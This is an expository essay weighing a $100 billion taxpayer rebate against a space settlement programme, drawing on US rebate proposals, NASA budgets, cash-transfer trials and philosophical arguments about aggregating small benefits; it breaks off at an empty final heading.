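# How to compare returning public money to taxpayers with investing in a multi-planetary species

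## What exactly is being compared?

A government can return money to the public in cash or put it into a large project. Welfare economics, which judges policies by their effects on people's wellbeing, has long studied such choices. Supporters of human settlement beyond Earth want humanity to become a "multi-planetary species", one that lives permanently on at least two worlds and could survive if life on one of them ended. Comparing a settlement with a cash payment is unusually hard because the payment helps people alive today within months, while the settlement might do most of its good centuries from now, for people who do not yet exist, or might fail and do very little.

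A rebate is a cash payment from public funds to residents or taxpayers. A settlement programme is public spending to establish a self-sustaining human population beyond Earth, one that could survive if supplies from Earth stopped. Recent American politics includes several examples of rebates but only the beginnings of a settlement programme so far.

### Rebates, promised and paid

In February 2025 James Fishback, who runs the investment firm Azoria Partners, proposed a "DOGE dividend". DOGE was the Department of Government Efficiency, through which Elon Musk hoped to cut $2 trillion from a federal budget of $6.8 trillion. Fishback wanted to send a fifth of the savings to 78 million tax-paying households and use the rest to pay down the national debt. A fifth of $2 trillion is $400 billion, or a little over $5,000 a household. But Swann (2025), in *Is it ‘official’ that Trump approved a $5,000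 ‘DOGE dividend’ stimulus?*, found that DOGE's website claimed savings of $55 billion and itemised about $8.6 billion. A fifth of the claimed savings would have come to about $141 a household, and a fifth of the itemised savings to about $22.

No dividend went out. *Trump's first term had real stimulus checks* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Congress's auditors later found that DOGE could not verify 96% of the savings it claimed on grants. From July 2025 President Trump also floated a $2,000 "tariff rebate" funded by import duties, but nobody received that either.

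The largest proposal came in September 2026, when Trump promised every American adult a $5,000 "Trump Dividend" if Republicans kept both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. *Trump tries to bribe Americans to vote Republican* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, put the likely cost at more than $1 trillion, far more than tariffs had raised. Democrats then won both houses, so the condition was not met. Gioino (2026), in *Trump promised every adult $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress*, estimated the cost at about $1.22 trillion and noted that the payments would have needed legislation whoever won.

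Governments do sometimes pay such sums. The three rounds of American pandemic cheques in 2020 and 2021 came to more than $814 billion, Gioino reported, and the first gave $1,200 to each eligible adult and $500 for each child, with less for people on higher incomes. The proposals also differ in whom they would pay, so two rebates of the same total size can do different amounts of good. Fishback's plan left out households that pay no tax, Trump's covered all adult citizens, and Vice President Vance suggested within an hour of Trump's speech that the wealthy would get nothing.

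### What NASA spends, and how little of it goes on settlement

Congress gave NASA $24.4 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, or about $72 for each of the 340 million US residents. For 2027 the Trump administration requested $18.8 billion, a cut of 23% according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President’s Budget Request* (2026). But the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill in May that would hold the total at $24.4 billion, and in November a Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion, as Smith (2026) reported in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*.

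Neither bill has become law. In late November, NASA was running on a stopgap funding law that keeps spending at last year's level until December 11. The White House had just asked Congress to add $2 billion to the next stopgap for Artemis, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon (Smith, 2026, *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*).

Most of NASA's money has little to do with settling other worlds. *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill* (Kiraly, 2026) lists $7.25 billion for science in the 2026 accounts and $4.2 billion for space operations, which include the International Space Station. Human exploration gets $7.8 billion, just under a third of the total and about $23 per US resident. Much of that pays for a rocket, a crew capsule and landers, which a settlement would need, but so would short visits.

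The nearest thing to settlement in NASA's plans is a base at the Moon's south pole, announced in March 2026. As the House Science Committee describes the plan, robotic landers would go first, semi-permanent equipment would follow from 2029, and from 2032 habitable modules at several sites would allow people to stay on the Moon continuously. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, estimated the base's cost at $20 billion over seven years, and agency leaders put all three phases at $30 billion over a decade. Even the finished base would rely on regular deliveries from Earth. NASA's work on Mars is at an earlier stage. A mission due to leave in late 2028 would carry three small helicopters to look for resources and landing sites. A settlement programme in the strict sense is therefore hypothetical, and would have to start roughly where the Moon base plan ends.

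### What else the money could do

The opportunity cost of spending money on one thing is the best other use the spender gives up. Comparing only two options can leave that use out. A settlement programme could be better than a rebate and still be a poor use of the money, because a third option could be better than both.

Debt reduction is a third candidate, and Fishback's own plan put four times as much into it as into cheques. Marc Goldwein of the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a Washington think tank, objected to the Trump Dividend for this reason: "We don't have surpluses to give away." The federal debt passed $40 trillion in August 2026, Fortune reported, and the yearly deficit is close to $1.8 trillion. In practice, the government would have to borrow to fund either a new rebate or a new space programme, and the public would owe that money back with interest. Paying off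 $100 billion of debt would remove only a quarter of one percent of it, but at an interest rate of 4% it would save $4 billion a year, or about $12 per resident.

Disaster prevention also competes for the money, most directly with settlement, because much of the case for settlement is that it would help humanity survive disasters. NASA's 2026 budget includes $300 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope to search for asteroids that will come near Earth. That amount is less than a 300th of $100 billion. If the aim is to lower the chance of human extinction, the settlement programme has to be a better use of the money than returning it to taxpayers, and also better than spending it on telescopes, vaccine research and other safeguards on Earth.

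### Concentrated in what sense?

People often describe the choice as one between a diffuse benefit and a concentrated one. A rebate is plainly diffuse, because it gives small gains to a great many people. But "concentrated" can describe where space spending goes, how many people gain from it, or how close together in time the gains arrive, and the spending can be concentrated in one of these senses but not another.

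| Use of the money | Where the spending goes | Who gains | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebate | Millions of separate payments | Every resident | Within months |
| Debt reduction | Holders of government bonds | Taxpayers, through lower interest bills | Over decades |
| Asteroid telescope | One project | Everyone within reach of an impact, if the warning comes in time | At an unknown date, or never |
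| Settlement programme | One project | Contractors and settlers at first; later, perhaps, everyone born after a catastrophe on Earth | Over centuries, or never |

The settlement programme puts its money into one project, but its benefits may spread more widely than the rebate's. An American rebate reaches 340 million people. If a settlement kept humanity going after a disaster on Earth, the people who gained could include every later generation, of every nationality, and they might far outnumber everyone alive now. Each of them would also gain much more than a cheque provides, because they would not have been born without the settlement. Population ethicists disagree, however, about whether being born benefits the person born.

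So the phrase "many small gains against one big project" describes the spending accurately but is misleading about the benefits. Someone who thinks governments should favour policies with widely shared benefits has no automatic reason to prefer the rebate. The rebate differs in that its benefits come early, are nearly certain, and go to people who can vote on it.

### One sum and one scale

The two options can be compared only if they cost the same. For example, each could cost $100 billion, which is about a twelfth of the Trump Dividend, five times Isaacman's estimate for the Moon base, and a little over four years of NASA's whole budget. As a rebate, it comes to about $294 for each of 340 million residents.

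Governments usually compare policies by cost-benefit analysis. Analysts list the people whom a policy would help or harm, estimate what each would pay to get the gain or avoid the loss, and add up the results. A $100 billion rebate leaves the Treasury $100 billion worse off and households $100 billion better off, so the net result is roughly zero, leaving aside administrative costs and any effect on the wider economy. A settlement programme uses up engineers' time, fuel and materials worth $100 billion, so it comes out ahead of the rebate only if people value its benefits at more than that.

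This simple version treats a dollar as equally valuable whoever receives it. It also needs to put a value on things that have no market price, especially safety. For safety, economists use the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks. It doesn't estimate what a particular person's life is worth, and few people would accept $10 million in return for certain death.

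At a round $10 million per statistical life, the $100 billion equals 10,000 statistical lives. The rebate would not itself save 10,000 people, but another use of the money would have to prevent more than 10,000 deaths, or do something that people value equally, to be worth more than the rebate. For a single resident, the $294 is worth as much as reducing their risk of dying by about 1 in 34,000. Federal agencies generally use higher figures. The Department of Transportation's was $13.2 million for 2023, which would lower the threshold to about 7,600 deaths. A round number is precise enough here because nobody knows the benefits of settlement that precisely.

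The benefits of settlement are also uncertain, so the comparison should use expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If a programme has a 1% chance of producing benefits worth $20 trillion and a 99% chance of producing nothing, its expected value is 0.01 × $20 trillion, or $200 billion, twice its cost. If the chance of success is 0.1% instead, the expected value falls to $20 billion and the rebate is clearly better.

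In terms of lives, the programme clears the hurdle when

probability of success × lives saved > 10,000.

The programme would have to save more than 10 million lives if its chance of success were 1 in 1,000, and more than 10 billion if its chance were 1 in a million. Ten billion is more people than are now alive, so at those odds the programme can pass only if the calculation includes people who have not been born.

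### Baum on cost-benefit analysis in space

The closest scholarly precedent for this comparison is Seth Baum's *Cost-benefit analysis of space exploration* (2009). Baum, who works on risks of global catastrophe, examined the ethical choices an analyst has to make before calculating whether space exploration is worth its price, but he did not attempt the calculation.

One is what to count as a cost or a benefit. A narrow cost-benefit analysis counts only money, often at market prices, while a broad one can count anything that matters. Space exploration has important benefits with no market price, and Baum names two: what people learn about their place in the universe, and a lower risk that humanity and other life from Earth will die out. He thinks the second is important in either kind of analysis. He considers space colonisation crucial to reducing that risk because Earth will not stay habitable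 forever, but says it might reduce the risk by less per dollar than some other options. These points are compatible because the end of Earth's habitability is so distant that it gives little reason to spend $100 billion on settlement this decade rather than later.

Another choice is whose costs and benefits to count, which economists call standing. Baum asks whether future humans and extraterrestrials should have standing. He points out that if extraterrestrials gained far more from resources than humans do, an analysis that counted everyone's gains equally could recommend that humans sacrifice themselves for them. This is a version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much more from resources than anyone else that maximising total wellbeing would mean giving it everything.

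Standing, meaning whose gains and losses count, matters for ordinary budgets too. Counting only present residents of the United States includes everyone the rebate would help but leaves out nearly everyone a settlement might help, since most of them would be foreign, unborn or both. An analyst who does this has almost decided the comparison before estimating any benefits.

Baum's last topic is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits lose weight in today's decision. Opinions on the right rate differ widely, but he argues that this may matter less than it seems, because the benefit of avoiding extinction may be large enough to justify a great deal of effort to reduce the risk under many views on discounting. That effort would include space exploration where it helps. The argument supports whatever reduces the risk most cheaply, and Baum doubts that this is always colonisation.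 It also depends on counting the interests of future people. If those interests don't count, extinction is still a catastrophe for the roughly eight billion people alive when it happens, but a settlement on Mars would not save the people who remained on Earth.

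## How much good does money do when it is handed back?

An extra dollar usually matters more to a poorer person, so simple cost-benefit analysis, which counts every dollar alike, is probably wrong as a measure of wellbeing. Most economists think that marginal utility, the extra wellbeing from one more dollar, diminishes as income rises. A $294 payment might keep the electricity on in a poor household and go unnoticed in a rich one.

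### The value of $294 at three incomes

To put numbers on this, economists use a utility function, a formula that converts consumption into wellbeing. The standard one is

u(c) = c^(1 − η) / (1 − η),

where c is what a person consumes in a year and η (the Greek letter eta) sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. The value of one more dollar is then 1/c^η. If η is 0, a dollar does the same good everywhere. At exactly 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the natural logarithm, u(c) = ln c, takes its place. With log utility, equal percentage gains do equal good, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 is worth as much as going from $200,000 to $400,000.

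Suppose three people each consume their whole income. The $294 rebate is 1.47% of a $20,000 income, 0.49% of $60,000 and 0.15% of $200,000. With log utility, the person on $20,000 gains ten times as much wellbeing as the person on $200,000. With η = 1.25, they gain about eighteen times as much (10^1.25).

The figure of 1.25 comes from Britain. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the British Treasury, put the plausible range for η at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25. They wanted the Treasury to use the same number in its welfare weights, which are multipliers that count money for more when it goes to poorer people. The Treasury's weights had used 1.3. A person's weight is

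(reference income ÷ person's income)^η,

so at 1.25 a pound going to someone on half the reference income counts for 2^1.25, or about 2.4 pounds. At the ends of the range it would count for 2 or 2.8. The table applies the 1.25 figure to the rebate, with $60,000 as the reference income.

| Yearly income | $294 as a share of income | Welfare weight | Weighted value of the $294 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.47% | 3.95 | $1,161 |
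| $60,000 | 0.49% | 1 | $294 |
| $200,000 | 0.15% | 0.22 | $65 |

The three cheques cost $882 and have a weighted value of $1,520, about 1.7 times as much. If each recipient represented a third of the country, weighting would raise the hurdle for a settlement programme from 10,000 statistical lives to about 17,000. But the result depends heavily on the reference income. If the reference were the average of the three incomes ($93,000), the same cheques would count for three times their cost. Freeman and Groom asked the Treasury to think carefully about whether to use the mean or the median, and found that departments apply the weights inconsistently. An analyst who weights the rebate has to weight the settlement's benefits against the same reference income, or the comparison means little.

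The weights also apply to the people who pay for the rebate. If each of the three people had paid $294 in tax to fund their own cheque, the weighted gains and losses would cancel. On this theory, the rebate raises total wellbeing only to the extent that it moves money from richer people to poorer people.

### An equal cheque or a tax refund

This matters for how a government hands the money back. A refund modeled on Fishback's dividend would go only to households that pay net tax. There are about 79 million of these, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What's up with the $5,000 DOGE stimulus checks?*, and each would get $1,266. An equal payment to every resident would instead reach 136 million households and give them an average of $735 each, assuming 2.5 people per household.

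Suppose the 57 million households that the refund leaves out have incomes of $20,000 and the others $80,000. Replacing the equal payment with the refund moves about $42 billion from the poorer group to the richer one, where each dollar does a quarter as much good under log utility. The equal payment then does about 2.3 times as much good in total as the refund, and nearly three times as much with η = 1.25. Real incomes vary more than this, and some households that pay no income tax are retired couples with a house and savings, whose low income overstates their need. Still, the refund could do more good only if the households it left out were on the whole better off than those it paid, and they are not. Its supporters need an argument that doesn't rest on wellbeing, such as that the money belonged to the taxpayers in the first place.

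By the same arithmetic, a payment to the poorer 57 million households alone would do more good than either.

### Does reported happiness follow the curve?

The utility function is an assumption, but survey data fit it fairly well. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed 1.7 million answers from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones had prompted them several times a day to rate how they felt. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as it would if η were 1. Kahneman and Angus Deaton had earlier found that happiness stopped rising somewhere below $90,000. The reanalysis found such a plateau only among the least happy fifth of people, above about $100,000. Even that threshold is doubtful, because the researchers took it from the older study instead of estimating it from the new data, as *The miseries that remain may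 yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) points out.

For a small rebate, how steeply happiness rises with income matters more than the shape of the curve. Median happiness at an income of $250,000 was only about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, than at $15,000. If that slope held, an extra $294 in a year would go with a rise of about 0.025 points for someone on $20,000 and less than 0.01 points for someone on $60,000. These figures are based on correlations, and happier people may earn more for reasons that a cheque would not reproduce.

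An experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. In Dwyer and Dunn (2022), *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, two anonymous donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each. Bendix reported in *Small study suggests money can buy happiness* that the recipients had to spend the money within three months and that a control group of 100 got nothing. Recipients became happier than the control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. People in the lower-income countries gained three times as much happiness as those in the richer ones, while households with incomes above $123,000 had no noticeable gain.

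Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, thought the finding was probably right but pointed out that a curve linking income to survey answers reflects both how money affects feelings and how people turn feelings into numbers. If people are reluctant to give themselves a 9 or a 10, the curve will flatten at the top even if extra money keeps doing just as much good. Nobody has yet separated the two effects, so the surveys support diminishing marginal utility but don't establish the value of η.

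### Large payments over several years

The largest recent American trial, run in Texas and Illinois by the non-profit research lab OpenResearch, tested far more money than any rebate would provide. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The larger payments added about 40% to an average household income of $29,900. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports that recipients worked one to two hours a week less and mostly used the time for leisure. Their households' other income fell by 28 cents for every dollar transferred. Recipients reported higher wellbeing in the first year, but by the second the difference from the control group was no longer statistically significant, and by the end it was slightly negative.

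Vivalt suspects hedonic adaptation, people's tendency to get used to better circumstances. *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard* also lists rival explanations. Recipients may have been disappointed that the money did not change more, incomes rose in both groups, which made the transfer a smaller boost, and the first year overlapped with the worst of the pandemic. Vivalt also notes that nobody turned the money down. If wellbeing means getting what one prefers, that counts in favour of cash even if mood does not improve.

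A German trial had different results. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025, updated March 2026) compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who got no payments. Life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, a large effect for a social programme. A combined index of mental health and wellbeing was still 0.36 standard deviations higher 18 months after the payments stopped.

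The effect was larger in Germany even though the recipients started out better off than the Americans, which is the opposite of what diminishing marginal utility would predict. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that control over the money explains the difference. They chose only people who lived alone, while the American payments went to households with three members on average. German health insurance and welfare benefits may also have freed recipients to spend the cash on changes they wanted to make. The German payments were also larger relative to income, raising it by between 46% and 110%. With 107 recipients, the German estimate is less precise than the American one, but the two trials together suggest that income alone is a poor predictor of who will benefit.

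### A few hundred dollars, once

The closest test of a small one-off payment found that recipients reported no benefit. In *How effective is (more) money?*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 5,243 poor Americans to receive $500, $2,000 or nothing during the pandemic. The $500 was about half a month's household income. At one week, six weeks and 15 weeks, both groups that got cash reported worse finances, mental wellbeing and health than the group that got nothing. Experts and members of the public had predicted clear improvements.

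Bank records show that recipients spent the money, apparently mostly on bills and other necessities. Recipients felt worse, and the researchers' best explanation is that the cash led them to look closely at what they owed, which was more than the payment could cover. They may still have been better off for having paid some of the bills. People in the control group were less likely to answer the later surveys, which may have made the effect look more negative than it was, but the researchers think it very unlikely that this hid a meaningful gain.

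Other one-off payments had similarly weak effects. The charity GiveDirectly sent $1,000 each to nearly 200,000 low-income households in 2020 and 2021, and two trials of the programme found few conclusive differences in wellbeing. One trial found less material hardship among the very poorest, according to Jaroszewicz and colleagues.

Government rebates of this size have a longer history, though economists have mainly studied what people did with the money. In 2008 the United States paid out about $100 billion in cheques of $300 to $600 per adult (Sokolova 2022, *Marginal Propensity to Consume in Recessions*). That is almost exactly the rebate in the running example. Equitable Growth's *Consumers initially spend less than a third of their stimulus checks* reports Sokolova's main result from 40 studies, which is that people spent about 29% of a $1,200 payment within three months.

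Household spending from the pandemic cheques of 2020 and 2021 shows who needed the money quickly. *Economic Impact Payments and Household Spending during the Pandemic* (Parker, Schild and colleagues, 2022) used a national survey to compare households that received payments with similar ones that received none or a different amount. On average, households spent about 24% of a payment in the three months when it arrived. In the first round, those with less than $2,000 in accessible savings spent at about two and a half times the rate of the middle group, while those with more than $12,500 barely changed their spending. The government had sent out about 145 million payments when employment had fallen by 22 million. *High-Frequency Spending Responses to Government Transfer Payments* (Cooper and Olivei, 2021) followed low-income cardholders, who had spent 66 cents of each stimulus dollar after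 16 weeks.

Good evidence shows that one-off payments reach people fast and that households short of cash use them soon. But we have no good evidence that a few hundred dollars makes people lastingly happier, and we probably never will. In the data of Killingsworth and colleagues, the correlation between happiness and log income is 0.09. If log incomes have a standard deviation of about 0.8, a 0.49% rise in income would go with a rise in happiness of about 0.00055 standard deviations. A trial would need roughly 50 million people in each group to detect an effect that small. The belief that $294 does a typical resident some good therefore rests on inference, mainly from the fact that people would rather have it than not. This inference is reasonable, but we can't learn much from it about how much good the money does.

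### What the rebate costs

If the government borrows to fund the rebate, the rebate is close to a loan for a resident who pays an average share of the interest, about $12 a year. It helps people who need cash now and would otherwise borrow at credit-card rates, but does little for people who could have borrowed at low interest rates or drawn on savings.

Inflation is a smaller worry at this scale. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Elaine Kamarck of the Brookings Institution called the DOGE dividend "ridiculous" but did not expect cheques large enough to push up prices. If households spent 29% of $100 billion in three months, they would raise American consumer spending for that quarter by about half of one percent. A settlement programme could add more to demand because, as Parker and colleagues point out, government purchases are spending by definition, while households save part of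 a cheque. That demand would build more slowly, since NASA would need years to spend $100 billion.

Taxes have a further cost. When the government taxes earnings, some people work less or rearrange their affairs to avoid the tax, so the public loses more than the Treasury collects. Economists combine these effects with a policy's benefits in a ratio called the marginal value of public funds, or MVPF:

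MVPF = what recipients would pay for the policy ÷ its net cost to the government.

The net cost includes later changes in tax revenue and benefit payments. A transfer that changes nobody's behaviour has an MVPF of 1, because each dollar is worth a dollar to the recipient and costs the government a dollar. In the OpenResearch study, recipients earned 28 cents less per dollar of transfer. If tax would have taken 15% of those earnings, the government loses another 4 cents and the MVPF falls to 0.96. Vivalt and colleagues also estimate that it is close to 1. A single $294 cheque would probably affect work even less.

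*A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, 2020) calculated the ratio for 133 American policies of the past half-century. Most policies for adults had ratios between 0.5 and 2. Spending on the health and education of low-income children averaged more than 5, and some of it paid for itself. Four large expansions of children's health insurance returned an average of $1.78 to the government for each dollar spent, because the children grew up to pay more tax and need fewer benefits.

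Estimated MVPFs for cuts in top tax rates ranged from 1.16 to infinity, with wide margins of error. A government could return money this way, and unlike a flat cheque, lower rates would undo some of the damage that taxes do. But the gains would go to people with low welfare weights. If they all went to people with incomes of $200,000, a tax cut would need an MVPF between 7 and 8 to match the equal cheque in the table.

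The rebate and the settlement programme in the running example both need the same $100 billion, so the cost of raising taxes does not favour either. The figures for children matter more, because they suggest a settlement programme could beat the rebate and still do much less good than spending on children. If new spending on children did as well as past programmes, $100 billion would bring benefits worth over $500 billion, or 50,000 statistical lives. But these figures are averages over policies that researchers chose to study, and the next programme might do worse.

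### Do the gains compound?

Defenders of present benefits also argue that helping people now can help people later. The best-known version of the underlying idea is in the economist Tyler Cowen's *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), which argues that societies should maximize sustainable economic growth, within the limits set by human rights, because growth compounds. After a century, an economy that grows at 2% a year is about 2.7 times as large as one that started at the same size and grew at 1%. Cowen counts leisure and the environment as well as market output in his measure of growth, and he gives the wellbeing of future people nearly full weight. On this view, money that people save and invest today could do most of its good long after they have died.

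A rebate is poorly suited to this, because people spend most of it. The German recipients saved about a third of their payments. The American recipients saved very little. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that people who received $36,000 over three years increased their assets by at most about $2,000 and their debts by $1,000 to $2,000. Households kept much of the pandemic money at first, but Parker and colleagues could not trace what happened to it in the long run.

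Suppose, generously, that Americans permanently saved a third of a $100 billion rebate. At a real return of 4%, the $33 billion would add about $1.3 billion a year to an economy of roughly $30 trillion, or less than one part in 20,000. This would raise the level of output once without changing the growth rate. If the government had borrowed the $100 billion, households would save $33 billion more and the government $100 billion less, so the country would have $67 billion less to invest and output would be lower.

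Some consumption is also investment, especially what parents spend on their children. OpenResearch reported in 2025 that parents who received the $1,000 a month spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. If those children later earn more, part of the money will have compounded. But a single payment of $294 is unlikely to have this effect. Cowen's argument supports spending the money on schools or research more than sending out cheques. It would support a settlement programme only if the programme made Earth's economy more productive or protected it from collapse.

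## Can many small gains outweigh one large good?

The rebate is worth as much as 10,000 statistical lives only because it pays $294 to each of 340 million people, most of whom would barely notice the money. Cost-benefit analysis routinely adds many people's gains into a single total, which philosophers call aggregation. Critics object that no number of trivial gains could justify leaving one person to die.

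### Arguments for adding up

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, listed five "mistakes in moral mathematics", one of which is ignoring tiny effects on large numbers of people. In his example, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert in agonising thirst. A thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will share it equally among the men. Once a hundred pints are in the cart, another pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to notice. Someone who dismisses imperceptible benefits must say that the other nine hundred people have no reason to add their water. Yet if they all add it, each man drinks a whole pint instead of a tenth of one.

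The argument assumes that pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice. Parfit at first suggested that people who reject this could still reach his conclusion if they judged each act by what the whole group achieves, but in *What We Together Do* (1988) he decided that nobody ever needs to appeal to such joint effects. The desert case also fits the rebate poorly, because the drops of water add up to a large benefit for each man, whereas nobody receives more than one $294 cheque. It fits taxation better, since taxpayers who each give up a little can together do a great deal for somebody.

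Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argued that harms to different people can be added up. On this view, enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to mutilation and death. If each step holds, and if "worse than" is transitive (when A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then some number of headaches is worse than a death. Someone who rejected the last step, from mutilation to death, would have to say that a single death is worse than the mutilation of everyone in the universe.

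Critics attack the premise of transitivity most. But even if the chain holds, it only ranks outcomes. As Norcross acknowledges, someone can agree that the headaches are worse in total and still think it wrong to kill a person to prevent them. He replies that most people already accept a similar tradeoff. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many American lives, but drivers would lose the convenience of higher limits, and few people think the government has a duty to impose one. The comparison is imperfect because drivers who run the extra risk also get the convenience.

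Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, used risk to compare one death with many headaches. One death is better than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average. But people would rather take that risk than have a headache all day. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding the risk is worth only $10 to each of them. It seems to follow that one death is better than five million headaches. However, the argument switches from counting deaths to considering what each person would choose for themselves, and a critic can reject that switch.

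### Arguments against

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the best-known counterexample. Equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him now only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match won't end for another hour. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching.

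His explanation comes from contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists ask what one could justify to each person, so people may object only on their own behalf, and their objections can't be added together. Jones can object to an hour of agony and each viewer can object to missing some football, but Jones's objection is stronger than any single viewer's.

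The Jones case is persuasive when the many gains are trivial, but a general ban on adding up benefits across people would also require saving one person from death instead of a million from paralysis. *On limited aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) quotes Scanlon's concession that numbers can matter when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater. The choice about the rebate also involves no one in Jones's position, unless another use of the money would rescue someone from serious harm.

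John Taurek went further in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). If a supply of medicine could save either one person who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each, he would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. He reasoned that each person stands to lose only their own life, and nobody suffers five deaths. That is true, but it doesn't follow that five deaths give no more reason to act than one. Taurek's view would allow a coin toss even between one person and a million, and a government that accepted it could not use a threshold such as 10,000 deaths.

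Larry Temkin accepts adding up serious harms but rejects adding up trivial ones. He thinks fifty cases of quadriplegia or severe psychosis are worse than virtually any number of nosebleeds. In reply to chains like Norcross's, he denies that "better than" is always transitive. He argues from three premises. First, a very bad pain is better than a slightly milder one that lasts twice as long. Second, pains form a continuum from torture to a sore hangnail. Third, a hangnail for one's whole life, however long, is better than two years of torture. Together, these premises imply a series of lives in which each is better than the next, yet the last is better than the first.

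The third premise is the weakest. Norcross calculates that the last life in Temkin's series would have to last more than 32 million years. Two years of torture would take up the same fraction of that life as 2.6 minutes of an eighty-year life, and few people can trust their intuitions about a hangnail that lasts so long.

### Counting only the claims that are large enough

Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep both intuitions. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls his version Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person has a claim to help if an option would make them better off. The claim is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted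 by strength.

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) tests whether a smaller claim can count against a larger one by asking whether the person who has it could permissibly put it first. Someone may save themselves from paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can. Frances Kamm defends a similar rule, based on our duty to put up with something like a sore throat to save a life, but she doubts that paraplegia is relevant to death in every context.

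The judgements behind the rule are common, at least among people interested in philosophy. Voorhoeve reports a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, in which 64% said enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. Only 4% said both could. Oregon officials also caused a public outcry in 1990 when they ranked capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis because it was more cost-effective.

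The rule can lead to circular choices, which is a well-known difficulty. Suppose a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion lost fingers outweigh the thousand cases of paraplegia, but a lost finger is too small to count against a death. The rule then favours preventing the paraplegia over the death, the lost fingers over the paraplegia, and the death over the lost fingers. If all three options are open, it favours preventing the paraplegia. Adding the option of saving one person from death therefore changes which of the other two groups gets help, even though nobody will act on that option.

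Voorhoeve thinks this is less strange than it looks. You may decline to house an asylum seeker because you want to live alone. But if you have promised your spare room to a friend, you may no longer keep it empty, though you may give it to the asylum seeker instead. The promise rules out keeping the room empty even if you never fulfil it, and he thinks a dying person's claim can also rule out an option even if nobody meets the claim. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's attempts to deal with the circular pattern fail.

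Limited aggregation causes more trouble when a government makes repeated decisions. Suppose a $100 million treatment would save one patient. Split among 340 million residents, that is 29 cents each, and nobody may put 29 cents before a stranger's life, so under limited aggregation the government should pay. If it does this for 10,000 patients, each resident pays $2,941 for a 1 in 34,000 reduction in their own risk of dying, which is worth $294 to them. Before knowing who would fall ill, every resident would have preferred to keep the money. A defender can reply that the government should judge the whole policy instead of each payment, but then the right answer depends on how it groups its decisions.

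### The rebate as a mixture of claims

Under limited aggregation, a claim to a cheque is serious if the money would keep the electricity on in a poor household, and trivial if a rich household wouldn't notice it. Voorhoeve similarly argues that colds are worth treating partly because a few turn into dangerous lung infections. If the cheque saved one resident in a thousand from eviction, the rebate would satisfy 340,000 serious claims. It is uncertain whether the cheque would have such an effect, since the poor Americans who received $500 in the trial by Jaroszewicz and colleagues reported no benefit.

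If the serious claims are what matter, an equal payment is a wasteful way to meet them. Dividing $100 billion among only those 340,000 people would give each $294,000, far more than it takes to prevent an eviction. Limiting payments to the poorest tenth of residents, even if they were only roughly identified, would allow $2,941 each. Welfare weights also favour paying poorer people, but they still give richer people's cheques some value, while limited aggregation gives those cheques none whenever the money could instead save someone's life.

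The rule also has trouble with groups whose members have claims of different sizes. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew on its way to save 100 people from a mild impairment, having judged that they outweigh ten people elsewhere who face a severe one. The crew then learns that the 100 are with another person, who is dying. If a claim counts only when it is large enough compared with the strongest claim on either side, the 100 mild impairments no longer count. The ten severe impairments outweigh the one death, so the crew must turn around. Likewise, finding one resident whose life a cheque would save could weaken the case for the rebate.

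The crew could instead compare each claim only with those on the other side. But Tomlin shows that two people facing the same harm can then count differently because of the group they happen to be in. Mann's *The relevance view* defends limited aggregation against Tomlin. Until its defenders agree on a version, a government can't use it to work out how much a rebate is worth, though every version discounts trivial claims when lives are at stake.

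### The settlement's small claims

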